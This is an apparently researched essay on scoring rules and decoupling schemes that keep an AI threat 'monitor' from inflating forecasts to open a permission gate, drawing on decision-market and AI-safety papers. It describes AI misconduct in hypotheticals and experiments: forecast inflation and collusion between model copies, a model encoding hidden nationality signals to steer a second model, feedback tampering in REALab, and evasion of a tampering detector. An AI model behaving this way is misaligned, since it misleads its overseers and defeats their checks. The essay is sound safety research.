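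The same example can test all the schemes. The monitor believes the chance of a pandemic is 0.12 if the links stay open and 0.01 if they close. It reports both figures and closes the links whenever the gate is open. The accuracy weight λ is 100, and an open gate is worth 1 unit to the monitor whatever it believes.

### A gate that sometimes stays shut at random

The false 0.20 goes untested because it always opens the gate. Suppose instead that the gate stays shut for a random 5% of the reports that pass the threshold. In those cases, the designers see what happens with the links open. Because this tests only one passing report in 20, they multiply the penalty by 20 to compensate.

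The chance and the multiplier cancel out. An honest report of 0.12 leaves the gate shut for certain and has an expected penalty of 10.56 units. A report of 0.20 has an expected penalty of

0.05 × 20 × 11.20 = 11.20

so the false report loses 0.64 units, exactly as it did for the island monitor, whose closures had no effect on the outcome.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, prove that this method works with any strictly proper score, as long as every action keeps some chance of being chosen whatever the forecasts. They also prove that the condition is unavoidable, which extends Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result to every rule that can leave an action with no chance. (The monitor's designers mainly need the forecast for open links. If they score only that one, the gate never has to open after a low report.)

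The random refusals apply to real emergencies too. At a belief of 0.90, closing the links would do 69 units of good on average, but the gate would forbid it one time in twenty. Making refusals rarer makes the penalties larger. A monitor that reports 0.20 loses 1,280 units if the gate stays shut and a pandemic follows. With a refusal rate of 1% instead of 5%, it would lose 6,400. Chen and colleagues show that the largest possible penalty grows without limit as the refusal rate approaches zero. They find the lowest workable rate by dividing the largest unweighted payment by the largest payment the decision-maker can make. If the monitor's designers could impose at most 1,000 units, and the unweighted penalty can reach 100, the gate would have to refuse at least one emergency in ten.

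Rare, heavy penalties are also hard to learn from, and *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* lists the high variance of the rewards as a drawback of the method. The penalty for the false report of 0.20 has a standard deviation of about 100 units, compared with about 20 on the island. A training process would need roughly ten times as many clusters to detect the same difference of 0.64.

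The decision maker must also keep the promise to follow the lottery. Chen and colleagues imagine a manager who asks experts which of two developers will finish a project on time. To get honest answers, she must sometimes hire the one she expects to be slower, which they call "simply not credible behavior". An automatic gate can keep the promise more easily than a manager, because it can follow the lottery exactly and its designers know the probabilities. But a health official could still close the links herself. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the decision rule, provided they trust that every action has some chance. A monitor that expected officials to overrule the lottery in every alarming case would lack that trust, and its inflated reports would again go untested.

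The lottery may be unnecessary if the forecaster is uncertain enough. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) finds that a lender can strictly reward honest forecasts while choosing the borrowers most likely to repay, because forecasters lack some information when they report. A monitor that knows the threshold is 0.20 has no comparable uncertainty.

Even a perfectly run lottery fixes only the score. The false report opens the gate 95% of the time, so the monitor gains 0.95 units from it and loses 0.64. The monitor therefore still inflates at any belief between about 0.103 and 0.20, a range barely narrower than the island's 0.10 to 0.20. The monitor that counts lost trade at a quarter of its true value gains even more. At a belief of 0.12, closure is worth 6 units to it, so it gains 5.7 from the false report. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude such outside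 payoffs from their model.

The designers could deduct units from the monitor's score each time the gate opens, in the spirit of Boutilier's rule that a scoring scheme must subtract whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. A deduction of 1 unit would make the monitor honest, but only because G is exactly 1. With a deduction of 1.5 units, the monitor would report beliefs between 0.20 and about 0.27 as just under 0.20 to avoid losing the units. No single deduction works for the monitor that undercounts lost trade, because the permission is worth 6 units to it at a belief of 0.12 and 13 units at 0.19.

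### Paying the forecaster in the designers' own utility

Another approach is to give the forecaster a stake in the decision's outcome. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a decision-maker who gives or sells the forecaster shares in her project that pay in proportion to her utility. The forecaster then wants whatever the decision-maker would want if she had the forecaster's information.

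The pandemic monitor's designers count a pandemic as a loss of 100 units and a closure as a loss of 20. Closure still leaves a 0.01 chance of a pandemic, so at a belief of 0.12 they expect to lose 12 units with the links open and 21 with them closed. A monitor scored by the designers' utility would therefore expect to lose 9 more units if it inflated its report to get the links closed. The two options break even at a belief of 0.21, so in this scheme the gate should open at 0.21.

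Unlike the lottery, this reward can outweigh the gain from the permission. A monitor that receives the designers' utility plus 1 unit from an open gate will inflate its estimate only when its belief is between 0.20 and 0.21. On the island, a range that narrow required an accuracy weight of 10,000.

Utility alone doesn't reward precision, though. The monitor gets the same utility whether it reports 0.12 or 0.05, since the links stay open either way. Boeken and colleagues prove that designers can add an accuracy score if they know that the best action always has at least Δ more expected utility than any other. The accuracy score must never vary by more than Δ, so that it can't change which action the forecaster prefers. If Δ were 5 units, the monitor's accuracy weight could be 5. Reporting 0.20 at a belief of 0.12 would then lose it only 0.03 units, but that is enough to discourage misreporting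 when the monitor has no other incentive to do it.

Threat estimates don't leave such a gap, because a cluster's probability can be arbitrarily close to the break-even point. The lack of a gap does little harm. With an accuracy weight of 5, the monitor would close the links too early when its belief is between about 0.202 and 0.21, and the designers would lose less than 1 unit as a result.

Oesterheld and Conitzer get precise reports without assuming a gap by offering the forecaster shares at a range of prices. Suppose a share pays 100 units if there is no pandemic and nothing if there is one, with 20 units deducted if the links close. If the forecaster puts the chance of a pandemic at 0.12 with the links open, a share is worth 88 units with them open and 79 with them closed. The forecaster leaves the links open and buys every share priced below 88 and no others, which reveals its belief.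 The prices must be the same whichever action follows, or the forecaster could profit by steering the decision towards the action with cheaper shares.

The purchases reveal only the expected utility of the recommended action, and Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that without further assumptions no scheme can strictly reward honesty about anything else without distorting the recommendation. If there are only two outcomes, overseers can calculate the probability from the expected utility. But if they asked for a forecast of the number of deaths, they could strictly reward honesty about the average harm but not about the chance of the worst case. With several experts, the scheme must also stop any of them from holding shares that pay when the project fails, because an expert that profited from a pandemic would have a reason not to warn of one.

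The main assumption is that the designers can write down their utility and make it the monitor's reward. If they could do that for the monitor that undercounts lost trade, they could correct its reward and would not need shares. If they have forgotten part of the lost trade themselves, the shares will contain the same error. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that the approach can fail if an outcome changes the decision-maker's utility function or her ability to report it honestly.

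Adding shares of the designers' utility to a faulty reward dilutes the fault without removing it. With one share added to its old reward, the monitor would count a pandemic as 200 units and a closure as 25, so it would want to close the links at any belief above 0.135. With nine shares, that threshold rises to 0.195.

### Scoring the error and leaving out the uncertainty

A forecaster can lower its expected Brier loss by making the outcome easier to predict. An obvious fix is to penalize it only for the forecast's error, called the *divergence*. For the Brier score, this is the squared distance between the forecast and the probability that results from it. Boeken and colleagues prove that, with a strictly proper score, a forecast that is accurate for whatever action follows has the smallest expected divergence, provided such a forecast exists.

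That proviso matters if the monitor gives only one forecast. If it believes the probability is 0.12, reporting 0.12 has no error. Reporting 0.20 opens the gate, which lowers the true probability to 0.01, so the monitor loses 3.61 units and gains only 1 from the open gate. But if it believes the probability is 0.30, no forecast it can give will be accurate. Reporting 0.20 again loses 3.61 units and gains 1, while reporting just under 0.20 keeps the gate shut and loses only 1. The monitor therefore understates the danger for any belief from 0.20 up to about 0.36, so the score that prevents a false alarm at 0.12 also suppresses true alarms.

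Separate forecasts for open and closed links avoid this, because an accurate pair always exists. If the monitor believes the risk is 0.12 with the links open and 0.01 with them closed, reporting those numbers gives a divergence of zero. Reporting 0.20 and 0.01 also gives zero, since the links close and nobody tests the 0.20. Inflating no longer improves the monitor's accuracy score, but it doesn't lower it either, so any gain from the permission is enough reason to inflate. Boeken and colleagues note that the divergence strictly rewards honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken, which again requires the lottery. If the gate stayed shut 5% of the time and the designers didn't multiply the penalty, the false report would lose just 0.03 units.

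The designers can't calculate the divergence from one cluster, because they see whether a pandemic occurred and not how likely it was. They have to estimate it from several similar clusters that received the same forecast and the same action. If there are n such clusters and a share s of them become pandemics, the estimate is

(s − r)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The subtracted term removes, on average, the part of the gap that comes from luck. Boeken and colleagues prove that this holds for any n of at least 2, so even a small sample gives the correct incentive to a forecaster that maximizes its average score.

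Single estimates can be far off. Suppose the monitor honestly reports 0.12 for each of ten clusters and the links stay open. If one becomes a pandemic, the estimated divergence is −0.0096, so the monitor gets a bonus. If none does, which happens about 28% of the time, the estimate is 0.0144, more than twice the true divergence of 0.0064 for a false report of 0.20 with the links open.

The method suits forecasts that come in large batches, such as next week's hospital admissions in several hundred districts. But serious disease clusters are few, and no two are quite alike. They also aren't independent, since one pandemic changes the conditions in which the next cluster appears.

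### When a forecast has limited influence

The monitor's designers might also choose a score that suits how much influence a forecast can have. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a question with two outcomes, designers who know a limit on that influence can make the error in the best-scoring report as small as they like.

The proof uses a score whose stakes grow exponentially with the forecast. If raising the report by one point moves the true probability by at most L points, and the stakes grow at a rate K, the report's error is at most L/K. A high K keeps reports close to the true probability because the incentive to steer the outcome depends on the stakes at the current forecast, while the penalty for misreporting depends on how fast the stakes grow.

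In the fleeing city example, raising the report by one percentage point raises the probability of a pandemic by a fifth of a point. K has to be 20 to keep the error to 0.01. The score lost to the same misreport then grows about 7.4 times with every 0.10 rise in the forecast, so the loss is nearly nine million times as large at 0.90 as at 0.10.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any score with this guarantee must have exponentially uneven stakes. A human expert, for example, might get millions of dollars for accurate forecasts near two-thirds and a few cents for accurate forecasts near a half. The researchers consider such scores impractical because an AI trained on one might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high.

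A threshold gate lacks the limit on influence that the proof requires, because the smallest change in the report can open it. A gate that opens gradually between 0.15 and 0.25 has one, but at a belief of 0.30 each point in the report moves the probability by 2.9 points. Keeping the error to 0.01 would then multiply the stakes by about four trillion for every 0.10. If the gate opened gradually over the whole range from 0 to 1, the factor would be about 18, but at a report of 0.20 the monitor could close only a fifth of the links.

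Uneven stakes don't help when there are three or more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any limit on influence, every proper score must allow some minimum error. When the influence is small, this minimum grows at least in proportion to it. The result would apply if overseers asked the monitor to distinguish between no spread, a regional epidemic and a pandemic.

In their simulations, the error under an ordinary Brier score averaged 0.10, but it was below 0.042 in a quarter of cases and above 0.138 in another quarter. The error correlated only loosely (0.31) with the strength of the forecast's influence, and depended more on where the accurate forecast lay. An ordinary score is therefore sometimes good enough, but overseers can't tell when just by measuring how much influence the forecaster has.

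A forecast's influence on the outcome matters less if training never rewards the forecaster for using it. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss methods that hold the true probability fixed while adjusting the forecast to match it, then measure the probability that results from the new forecast and repeat. If this process converges, the forecast is accurate, and the forecaster hasn't chosen it to make the world more predictable.

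With a threshold gate, the monitor's reports may never settle. Suppose the monitor first reports 0.30 for clusters of that kind. The gate opens, which lowers the probability to 0.01, so the monitor next reports 0.01. The gate then stays shut, the probability returns to 0.30, and the cycle repeats. A gate that opens gradually as the report rises from 0.15 to 0.25 produces the same cycle if the monitor adopts each new figure in full. If the monitor moves only a fifth of the way toward each new figure, its reports settle at the accurate value of about 0.188.

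### Audits that check the report against the evidence

An audit compares the report with what the evidence supported, without waiting to see whether a pandemic occurs. A fine added to an ordinary accuracy score never fully removes the distortion, so Chan proposes dropping the accuracy score. The forecaster gets a flat payment minus an expected fine that grows with the distance between its report and the original probability. The outcome no longer affects its pay, so it gains nothing by steering the outcome.

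If the fine is 100 times the squared distance between the report and the belief, a monitor that believes 0.12 and reports 0.20 loses 0.64 units. Auditors could check one report in twenty, chosen at random, and multiply the fine by 20. Unlike the random gate, random audits would leave no emergency unanswered. But they have the same limit as an accuracy score on the island, because a monitor that gains 1 unit from an open gate still inflates its report whenever its belief is between 0.10 and 0.20.

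The scheme also needs auditors who can judge the original probability, and Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one. With a squared fine, if the auditors' estimates are right on average, their errors raise the expected fine by the same amount whatever the monitor reports, so its best report is still its belief. But if the auditors always overestimate by 0.05, the monitor does best to report 0.05 above its belief.

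Auditors who know less than the monitor are a bigger problem, because the monitor minimizes its fine by reporting what it expects them to conclude. If the monitor has noticed a mutation that makes the true probability 0.30, but the auditors would miss the mutation and estimate 0.12, the fine pushes the monitor's report towards 0.12. This score penalizes the monitor for forecasting better than the auditors, even though the designers wanted an AI because it might forecast better than people.

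Chan also finds it unclear how to fine an algorithm. During training, designers can subtract the fine from the reward. After deployment, a fine will deter only a system that still learns from its rewards or considers them when planning.

### Forecasters that compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* uses competing forecasters instead of an auditor. Two or more forecasters report the probability of each outcome for each action. Each forecaster's reward is its own accuracy score minus the average of the others' scores, so the rewards add up to zero. If closing the links makes the outcome easier to predict, every forecaster's score rises equally and their rewards stay the same, so none of them has a reason to steer the decision.

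In the paper's main version, the decision-maker combines the forecasts by considering, for each action, the one she would most like to be true. For open links, this is the forecast with the lowest chance of a pandemic, so the gate opens only if every forecaster reports a chance of at least 0.20.

Suppose two monitors both believe the probability of a threat is 0.12. If one reports 0.20 and the other is honest, the gate stays shut, the first loses 0.64 units and the second gains 0.64. If both report 0.20, the gate opens and their rewards are equal, but either could gain 0.64 by reporting honestly instead. So if the monitors care only about their scores, a false alarm can't last. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves more generally that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes her preferred action and has accurate forecasts for it. It also proves that among scores that treat all outcomes, actions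 and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

The result changes if each monitor gains 1 unit when the gate opens. Honest reports are still stable, because neither monitor can open the gate alone. But a pair of false reports is now stable too, because a monitor that switched to honesty would gain 0.64 units of score and lose the 1 unit from the gate. Both monitors also prefer the false pair, since it gives them 1 unit each and they get nothing if both are honest.

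The designers can avoid this by choosing a rival that has no use for the permission, because it will always take the 0.64. The forecasters could still collude. Their scores always add up to zero, so they can't gain as a group from the scores alone, but opening the gate adds an outside benefit that they can share. If one monitor gains 1 unit from the gate and can pass anything of value to its rival, a bribe of between 0.64 and 1 unit makes both better off. A larger gain from the gate makes such a deal easier.

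Averaging the forecasts would be a worse choice for a gate. The paper proves that averaging works for two forecasters with no stake in the decision. But a monitor that wanted the links closed could report 0.40, and even if its rival reported zero, the average would be 0.20, which is enough to close the links. Nobody would then score the 0.40 forecast.

#### Copies of the same model

The easiest rival to provide for an AI is another copy of itself. In experiments for *Joint Scoring Rules*, forecasting models learned to predict outcomes in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models without a rival steered the decision-maker towards actions with predictable outcomes, so they became very accurate about the actions she took. Their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and her results stopped improving.

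Other models competed against either an exact copy of themselves or a slightly different version made by switching off random parts of the network. Both kinds of competition kept accuracy and the decision-maker's results rising. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it, and did so faster and more thoroughly with slightly different versions than with exact copies.

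An exact copy works as a rival in training because the procedure holds the copy's forecast fixed while adjusting the model. A deployed monitor that can plan, and knows its rival is an identical copy with the same evidence, might instead expect the copy to report whatever it reports. An honest report would then never earn the 0.64 units, because both monitors would switch together and their scores would stay equal. Two such monitors would inflate their forecasts for any gain above zero, however heavily the designers weighted accuracy. Slightly different copies might still predict each other well enough for this to happen. The experiments can't settle the question because their models could gain nothing from any action except a better score.

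Copies also tend to share mistakes. If both trust the same alarming simulation too much, both report 0.20 and neither loses to the other. More varied rivals are more likely to expose an error, but the proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose one monitor correctly puts the probability at 0.30 and a less informed rival puts it at 0.12. The better monitor earns 3.24 units from its rival, but the gate uses the lower figure and stays shut, so the designers lose an expected 9 units.

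| Scheme | What it requires | Incentive that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random refusals with weighted penalties | a lottery that nobody overrules, even in emergencies | almost all of the gain from the permission |
| Payment in the designers' utility, plus a small accuracy score | a correct account of the designers' costs | inflation close to the break-even point, or wherever the account is wrong |
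| Divergence scoring | many similar clusters with the same forecast and action | with separate forecasts for each action, any gain from the permission |
| Exponential scores | two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence | no guarantee at a sharp threshold; the gain from the permission at any gate |
| Flat payment with audits | auditors who are right on average | the gain from the permission, and a reason to echo the auditors |
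| Competing forecasters | well-informed rivals that gain nothing from the gate | collusion, and joint inflation by copies that predict each other |

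## Removing the AI's influence over its own gate

Under most scoring schemes, the pandemic monitor still has something to gain from an open gate, but the loss from a false report is meant to be larger. *Decoupling* instead prevents the monitor from influencing the estimate that opens the gate or the judgements used to train the monitor. Designers can do this when they build the system, by changing the gate's inputs or what counts towards the monitor's reward, or during training, by changing which of the monitor's reports receive feedback.

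### A separate estimator

In the simplest design, a separate model's estimate controls the gate, so the monitor's report no longer affects it. The monitor still issues advisories and decides whether to close the links once the gate is open. Human institutions separate roles for similar reasons. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* gives the example of judges, who may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

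The estimator must not gain from an open gate either. If designers rewarded it for accuracy on live clusters, it would have a reason to inflate its threat estimates, because closed links make the outcome easier to predict. Designers could instead train it on past outbreaks and then freeze it, or score it only on questions that a closure cannot affect.

The monitor may still influence the gate through the text the estimator reads. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash process loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone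 of its rewrite. It wrote that a Welsh teacher, whom it was supposed to accept, had a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but when the same teacher was English, it described the same finances as leaving "very little disposable income".

In another version, a frozen model made the second decision, and the first model learned to steer it in the same way. This worked even though the frozen model wasn't learning and gained nothing from it, so a separate estimator could be just as easy to mislead. The estimator should therefore read the case counts and laboratory results directly, and never the monitor's summary.

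If the monitor chooses which evidence to collect, it can still influence an estimator that sees the raw evidence. The broad test described earlier would raise an honest estimator's figure to 0.20 for 60 clusters in 100, just as it raised the monitor's own. Someone else has to choose the tests, or the designers have to fix them in advance. The monitor can also influence the estimator through training data, for example if the estimator learns from old clusters that the monitor labelled as mild or severe. And if the monitor makes the danger worse by withholding a warning, an accurate estimate will rise too.

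Designers also need to ask the estimator the right question. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who relies on a prediction market to judge the loan summaries. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without telling her why. A pandemic estimator could fail similarly if officials asked whether a closure would "turn out well". If no pandemic followed, the closure would look like a success even if there was never much danger.

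### What the gate loses without the best forecaster

If the monitor has information that the estimator lacks, taking the gate away from the monitor wastes that information. Suppose the estimator assigns a probability of 0.12 to each of 100 clusters and is right on average. The monitor has detected a mutation in 20 of them, so it can correctly assign 0.32 to those 20 and 0.07 to the other 80. As in the island example, closing the links prevents all 100 units of harm and loses 20 units of trade, and the accuracy weight is 100.

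| What sets the gate | Closures | Designers' expected gain over never closing |
|---|---|---|
| An honest monitor's report | the 20 clusters with the mutation | 240 |
| The separate estimator | none | 0 |
| The report of a monitor that counts lost trade as 5 units | all 100 | −800 |

Designers who use the estimator give up a gain of 240 units to avoid a loss of 800. It is the better choice if they think there is more than about a 23% chance that their monitor is the kind that inflates threat estimates.

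A compromise is to let the monitor's report count for a share w of the figure that the gate uses. With the estimator at 0.12, the monitor then has to report

r = 0.12 + 0.08/w

to bring the combined figure to 0.20. The smaller its share, the more it has to exaggerate, and the accuracy penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration. At a belief of 0.12, a monitor with full control loses 0.64 units by opening the gate. With a share of a quarter, it has to report 0.44 and loses 10.24 units, more than the 7 it would gain.

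In this example the compromise works better than either extreme. With full control, the monitor that undercounts lost trade opens the gate at any belief above about 0.068. With a quarter share, it does so only above 0.14, so it closes the links for the 20 dangerous clusters and leaves the other 80 alone. But the reports are no longer honest, so overseers couldn't take the figures literally. Even a monitor that counts costs correctly would report a belief of 0.32 as 0.44, because it would lose 1.44 units of accuracy reward and gain 12 units from the closure.

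The monitor could also send the estimator its evidence, such as the genetic sequence that shows the mutation. That would recover most of the lost knowledge if the estimator understood the mutation's importance. But the monitor could then send alarming sequences and withhold reassuring ones, unless the laboratory sent every sequence automatically.

### The estimate that a safe policy would have produced

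A separate estimator still counts danger that the monitor caused, so the monitor could gain permissions by increasing the danger. To prevent this, the gate could use the estimate that would have resulted if the monitor had behaved differently.

Everitt and colleagues describe this idea for reward functions. In one of their grid worlds, an agent's reward function mistakenly rewards collecting rocks instead of diamonds, and a user corrects it whenever the agent visits. An ordinary agent may get more reward by avoiding the user or changing the reward function itself. Their alternative is an agent that maximises the reward function that would be in place if it had followed a fixed "safe" policy, which here means going to the user and staying there. This agent works out that the user would have corrected the mistake, so it collects diamonds. It can't change this hypothetical reward function, because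 its actual actions don't affect what would have happened under the safe policy.

For the monitor, the safe policy might be to order the same standard tests for every cluster and pass on every warning immediately. The gate would use the estimate that this policy would have produced, so the monitor's actual choices could not affect the gate by changing the evidence or the danger itself. If the monitor withholds a warning from ferry operators and the true probability rises from 0.12 to 0.20, the gate still uses 0.12, because the safe policy would have sent the warning.

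Calculating what would have happened is difficult. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent can learn to estimate this only if the relevant causes work the same way in the actual and hypothetical worlds. The data come from the actual world, which the monitor has influenced, so errors in the calculation can give the monitor another way to open the gate. Suppose the calculation counts only half of the warnings' real effect. If withholding warnings raises the true probability to 0.20, the calculation subtracts 0.04 instead of 0.08 and arrives at 0.16, so the gate stays shut. But if the monitor keeps withholding warnings until the true probability reaches 0.28, the calculation subtracts 0.08 instead of 0.16 and arrives at 0.20, so the gate opens.

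Even if the calculation is perfect, the agent has an incentive to find out what the hypothetical reward function would be, according to Everitt and colleagues. This incentive is often useful, but they warn that it might lead an agent to forcefully interrogate its user. Similarly, a monitor might press overstretched hospitals for data that helps it predict when the gate will open.

The design can also ignore real information. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent may disregard a genuine correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Suppose the monitor orders an extra wastewater test, which shows that the probability is 0.30. The safe policy's standard tests alone would have led to an estimate of 0.12, so the gate stays shut and the designers lose an expected 10 units. The same happens if a software fault delays a warning and the danger rises to 0.30. The gate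 then stays shut in an emergency because the monitor helped to cause it, so a person would need the power to close the links.

Designers can avoid the hypothetical calculation for the tests. An independent laboratory could run the standard tests on every cluster, whatever else the monitor ordered, and the gate could use only those results. The monitor could then affect the gate only by changing the outbreak.

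### Leaving the gate out of the AI's objective

The designers could instead let the monitor's report control the gate but not reward the monitor for the result. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes this for any part of the world that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. The agent's reward counts the effects of its action along every path except those through the protected part. For the monitor, the reward for a report r would be

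U(r, gate as set by r₀)

where U is the total reward and r₀ is a default report that doesn't depend on r. The report has its usual effect on the accuracy score, but the calculation holds the gate where r₀ would have put it. Suppose r₀ would leave the gate shut. At a belief of 0.12, the monitor then expects the same loss of 12 units from a pandemic whatever it reports, and a report of 0.20 only loses it 0.64 units of accuracy reward.

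An agent trained in this way can still take advantage of changes to the protected part that it didn't cause. In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 unit and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent could push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because its objective scores each action as though the person had stayed put. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short path. Likewise, a monitor could close the links whenever the gate was open, without having a reason to open the gate.

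The default affects decisions made in advance. If the objective assumes that the gate always stays shut, the monitor has no reason to prepare for a closure, for example by arranging extra staff at the ports. Designers could instead set the default by simulating a trusted forecaster's reports, so the monitor would expect the gate to open when those reports would have opened it.

This approach also removes the reward for making outcomes predictable, because the calculation holds the gate fixed and the score therefore compares every report with the same outcome. But if the gate has opened, nobody can see what would have happened with it shut. According to the paper, experiments alone generally can't identify such effects beyond a single time step. A simulator can identify them by replaying the same outbreak with the gate held shut, so the method suits training on simulated outbreaks better than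 learning from real ones.

The AI's report still affects the gate, but the AI is no longer rewarded for using that influence. An honest error that turns 0.12 into 0.20 will still close the airports. The paper therefore requires the protected part to be *stable*, meaning that an agent with no wish to influence it is unlikely to harm it by accident. A sharp threshold is a poor candidate because a small error can open the gate. In the paper's simulation of a content recommender, protecting users' preferences slowed their drift but didn't stop it, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

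Designers must also leave out of the monitor's objective every route by which a report can lead to a closure. If they leave out only the automatic gate, the monitor can still gain by alarming an official who can close the links herself.

### Decoupled approval

An AI's threat report can open the gate that sets its permissions, and in training it can also influence the people who judge the report. If an alarming report makes overseers grade more generously, training will reinforce alarming reports even though the overseers meant to reward accuracy.

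Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose that the agent take one action and receive feedback on another. The feedback is *approval*, a score for how good an action is, including its later consequences. The agent therefore needs to maximise only the immediate score. Applied to threat reports, each round of training would go as follows:

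1. The monitor sees the evidence s. Its current policy, π, gives each possible report a probability.
2. It draws a report a from those probabilities. This report goes to the gate and takes effect.
3. It draws a second report k from the same probabilities, independently of the first. Overseers judge this one, and it never reaches the gate.
4. The overseers' true score for k is δ(s, k), but the monitor receives a score d, which the effects of a may have distorted.
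5. Training changes the policy's parameters, θ, by the rule

θ(new) = θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here α is the step size, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction that makes report k more likely. A high score for k therefore makes the monitor more likely to report k in future. Ordinary training uses the same rule with k equal to a.

The method relies on an assumption about tampering, that it adds the same amount c to the score of every report the overseers might judge. The amount can depend on the report that took effect, but not on the one under judgement. Then d = δ(s, k) + c. Because the monitor draws a and k independently, the average update splits into two parts:

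E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The first part is the update that honest feedback would give. The second part is zero, because the average of ∇ log π is the sum of π · (∇π/π) over all reports, which is the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so its gradient is 0. The average update therefore doesn't depend on c, however large c is.

In a small example adapted from Uesato and colleagues, the monitor reports either an honest 0.12 or an inflated 0.20, each half the time. Overseers would give the honest report a score of 1 and the inflated one 0, but whenever an inflated report takes effect, it adds 10 to whatever score they give.

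| | 0.12 takes effect | 0.20 takes effect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers judge 0.12 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Overseers judge 0.20 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Ordinary training scores the report that took effect, so it compares 1 with 10 and reinforces inflation. Decoupled approval compares the two averages, and the honest report scores 1 point higher, the same margin as without tampering.

Independence between the action taken and the action asked about is easy to lose by accident. Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score. The two actions are drawn independently at each step, but they are correlated over the course of training because both depend on a changing policy. When the policy favours tampering, the agent tampers and asks about tampering more often, so questions about tampering tend to coincide with inflated scores. Uesato and colleagues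 correct for this by making the update larger when the policy was less likely to ask the question. In the small case, agents trained with the correction preferred the right action at least 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs. Agents trained without it reached that level in 15 runs, and agents trained on the action taken reached it in none.

### Whether tampering shifts every judgement equally

The assumption is plausible for some kinds of tampering. A closure that made overseers grateful might raise all their scores by a similar amount. A monitor might also hack the scoring software and add 10 to every score.

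It fails if an alarming report changes what overseers believe about the danger. Once airports have closed and newspapers have covered the outbreak, overseers may think that 0.20 was right and 0.12 was too low. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if taking it raises the feedback for that action in particular. They consider their assumption too strong for many real settings.

Decoupling still helps in such cases if the monitor rarely inflates its reports at the start. Suppose overseers normally give the honest estimate, 0.12, a score of 1 and the inflated estimate, 0.20, a score of 0. After an inflated report takes effect, they instead give 0.12 a score of 0 and 0.20 a score of 4. Under ordinary training, the honest report scores 1 and the inflated one scores 4, so training always favours inflation. With decoupling, if a share x of the reports that take effect are inflated,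 the honest report scores 1 − x on average and the inflated one scores 4x. Training therefore favours honesty if the monitor inflates less than a fifth of the time, and inflation if it does so more often. Uesato and colleagues suspected that a rare self-aggrandizing action might do little harm, but they left the proof to later work.

Designers can also protect the overseers directly by showing them only the evidence and the report, without revealing which report took effect, though this wouldn't work for an outbreak in the news. Alternatively, overseers could judge each report before it takes effect. Uesato and colleagues describe this as impractical in general, because a person would have to keep up with every action. It is practical for a monitor that handles ten serious clusters a year, as long as the judgement doesn't delay an urgent closure.

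Overseers can judge a threat estimate that never takes effect more easily than most actions that are never carried out. To judge whether a robot should have turned left, its supervisor has to imagine what would have followed, but an overseer can compare a threat estimate of 0.12 directly with the evidence. She still has to know what the evidence supports, so a monitor that knows more than its overseers will learn to report what they would conclude, as it does under an audit.

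Designers could avoid relying on the overseers' opinions by scoring the judged report against what happens. Suppose closure cuts the probability of a pandemic from 0.12 to 0.01. The expected Brier losses are then:

| | 0.12 takes effect; links open | 0.20 takes effect; links closed |
|---|---|---|
| Score the report 0.12 | 0.1056 | 0.0220 |
| Score the report 0.20 | 0.1120 | 0.0460 |

An ordinary accuracy score compares 0.1056 with 0.0460, so it rewards inflation. Decoupling compares the two reports within each column, and 0.12 does better in both. The monitor can no longer improve its score by making the outcome easier to predict, even though the shift isn't the same for both reports. Decoupling doesn't help at a probability of 0.30, where no single report is accurate.

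### The REALab experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent can physically interfere with its own feedback. The simulator stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each, then stands on a sensor to unlock a room with a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

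| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
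| Secure reward that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

With a secure reward, the agent gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably reflects accidental collisions. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched that rate and lost little of the score. Most of the improvement over ordinary reward came from using approval and maximising only the immediate score. With those two changes alone, agents tampered when they came across a block on their way to an apple, but didn't seek blocks out. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

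The detector's failure suggests that training a monitor against a test for inflation could teach it to evade the test. The detector caught every tampering episode by an agent that had trained without it, but an agent that trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

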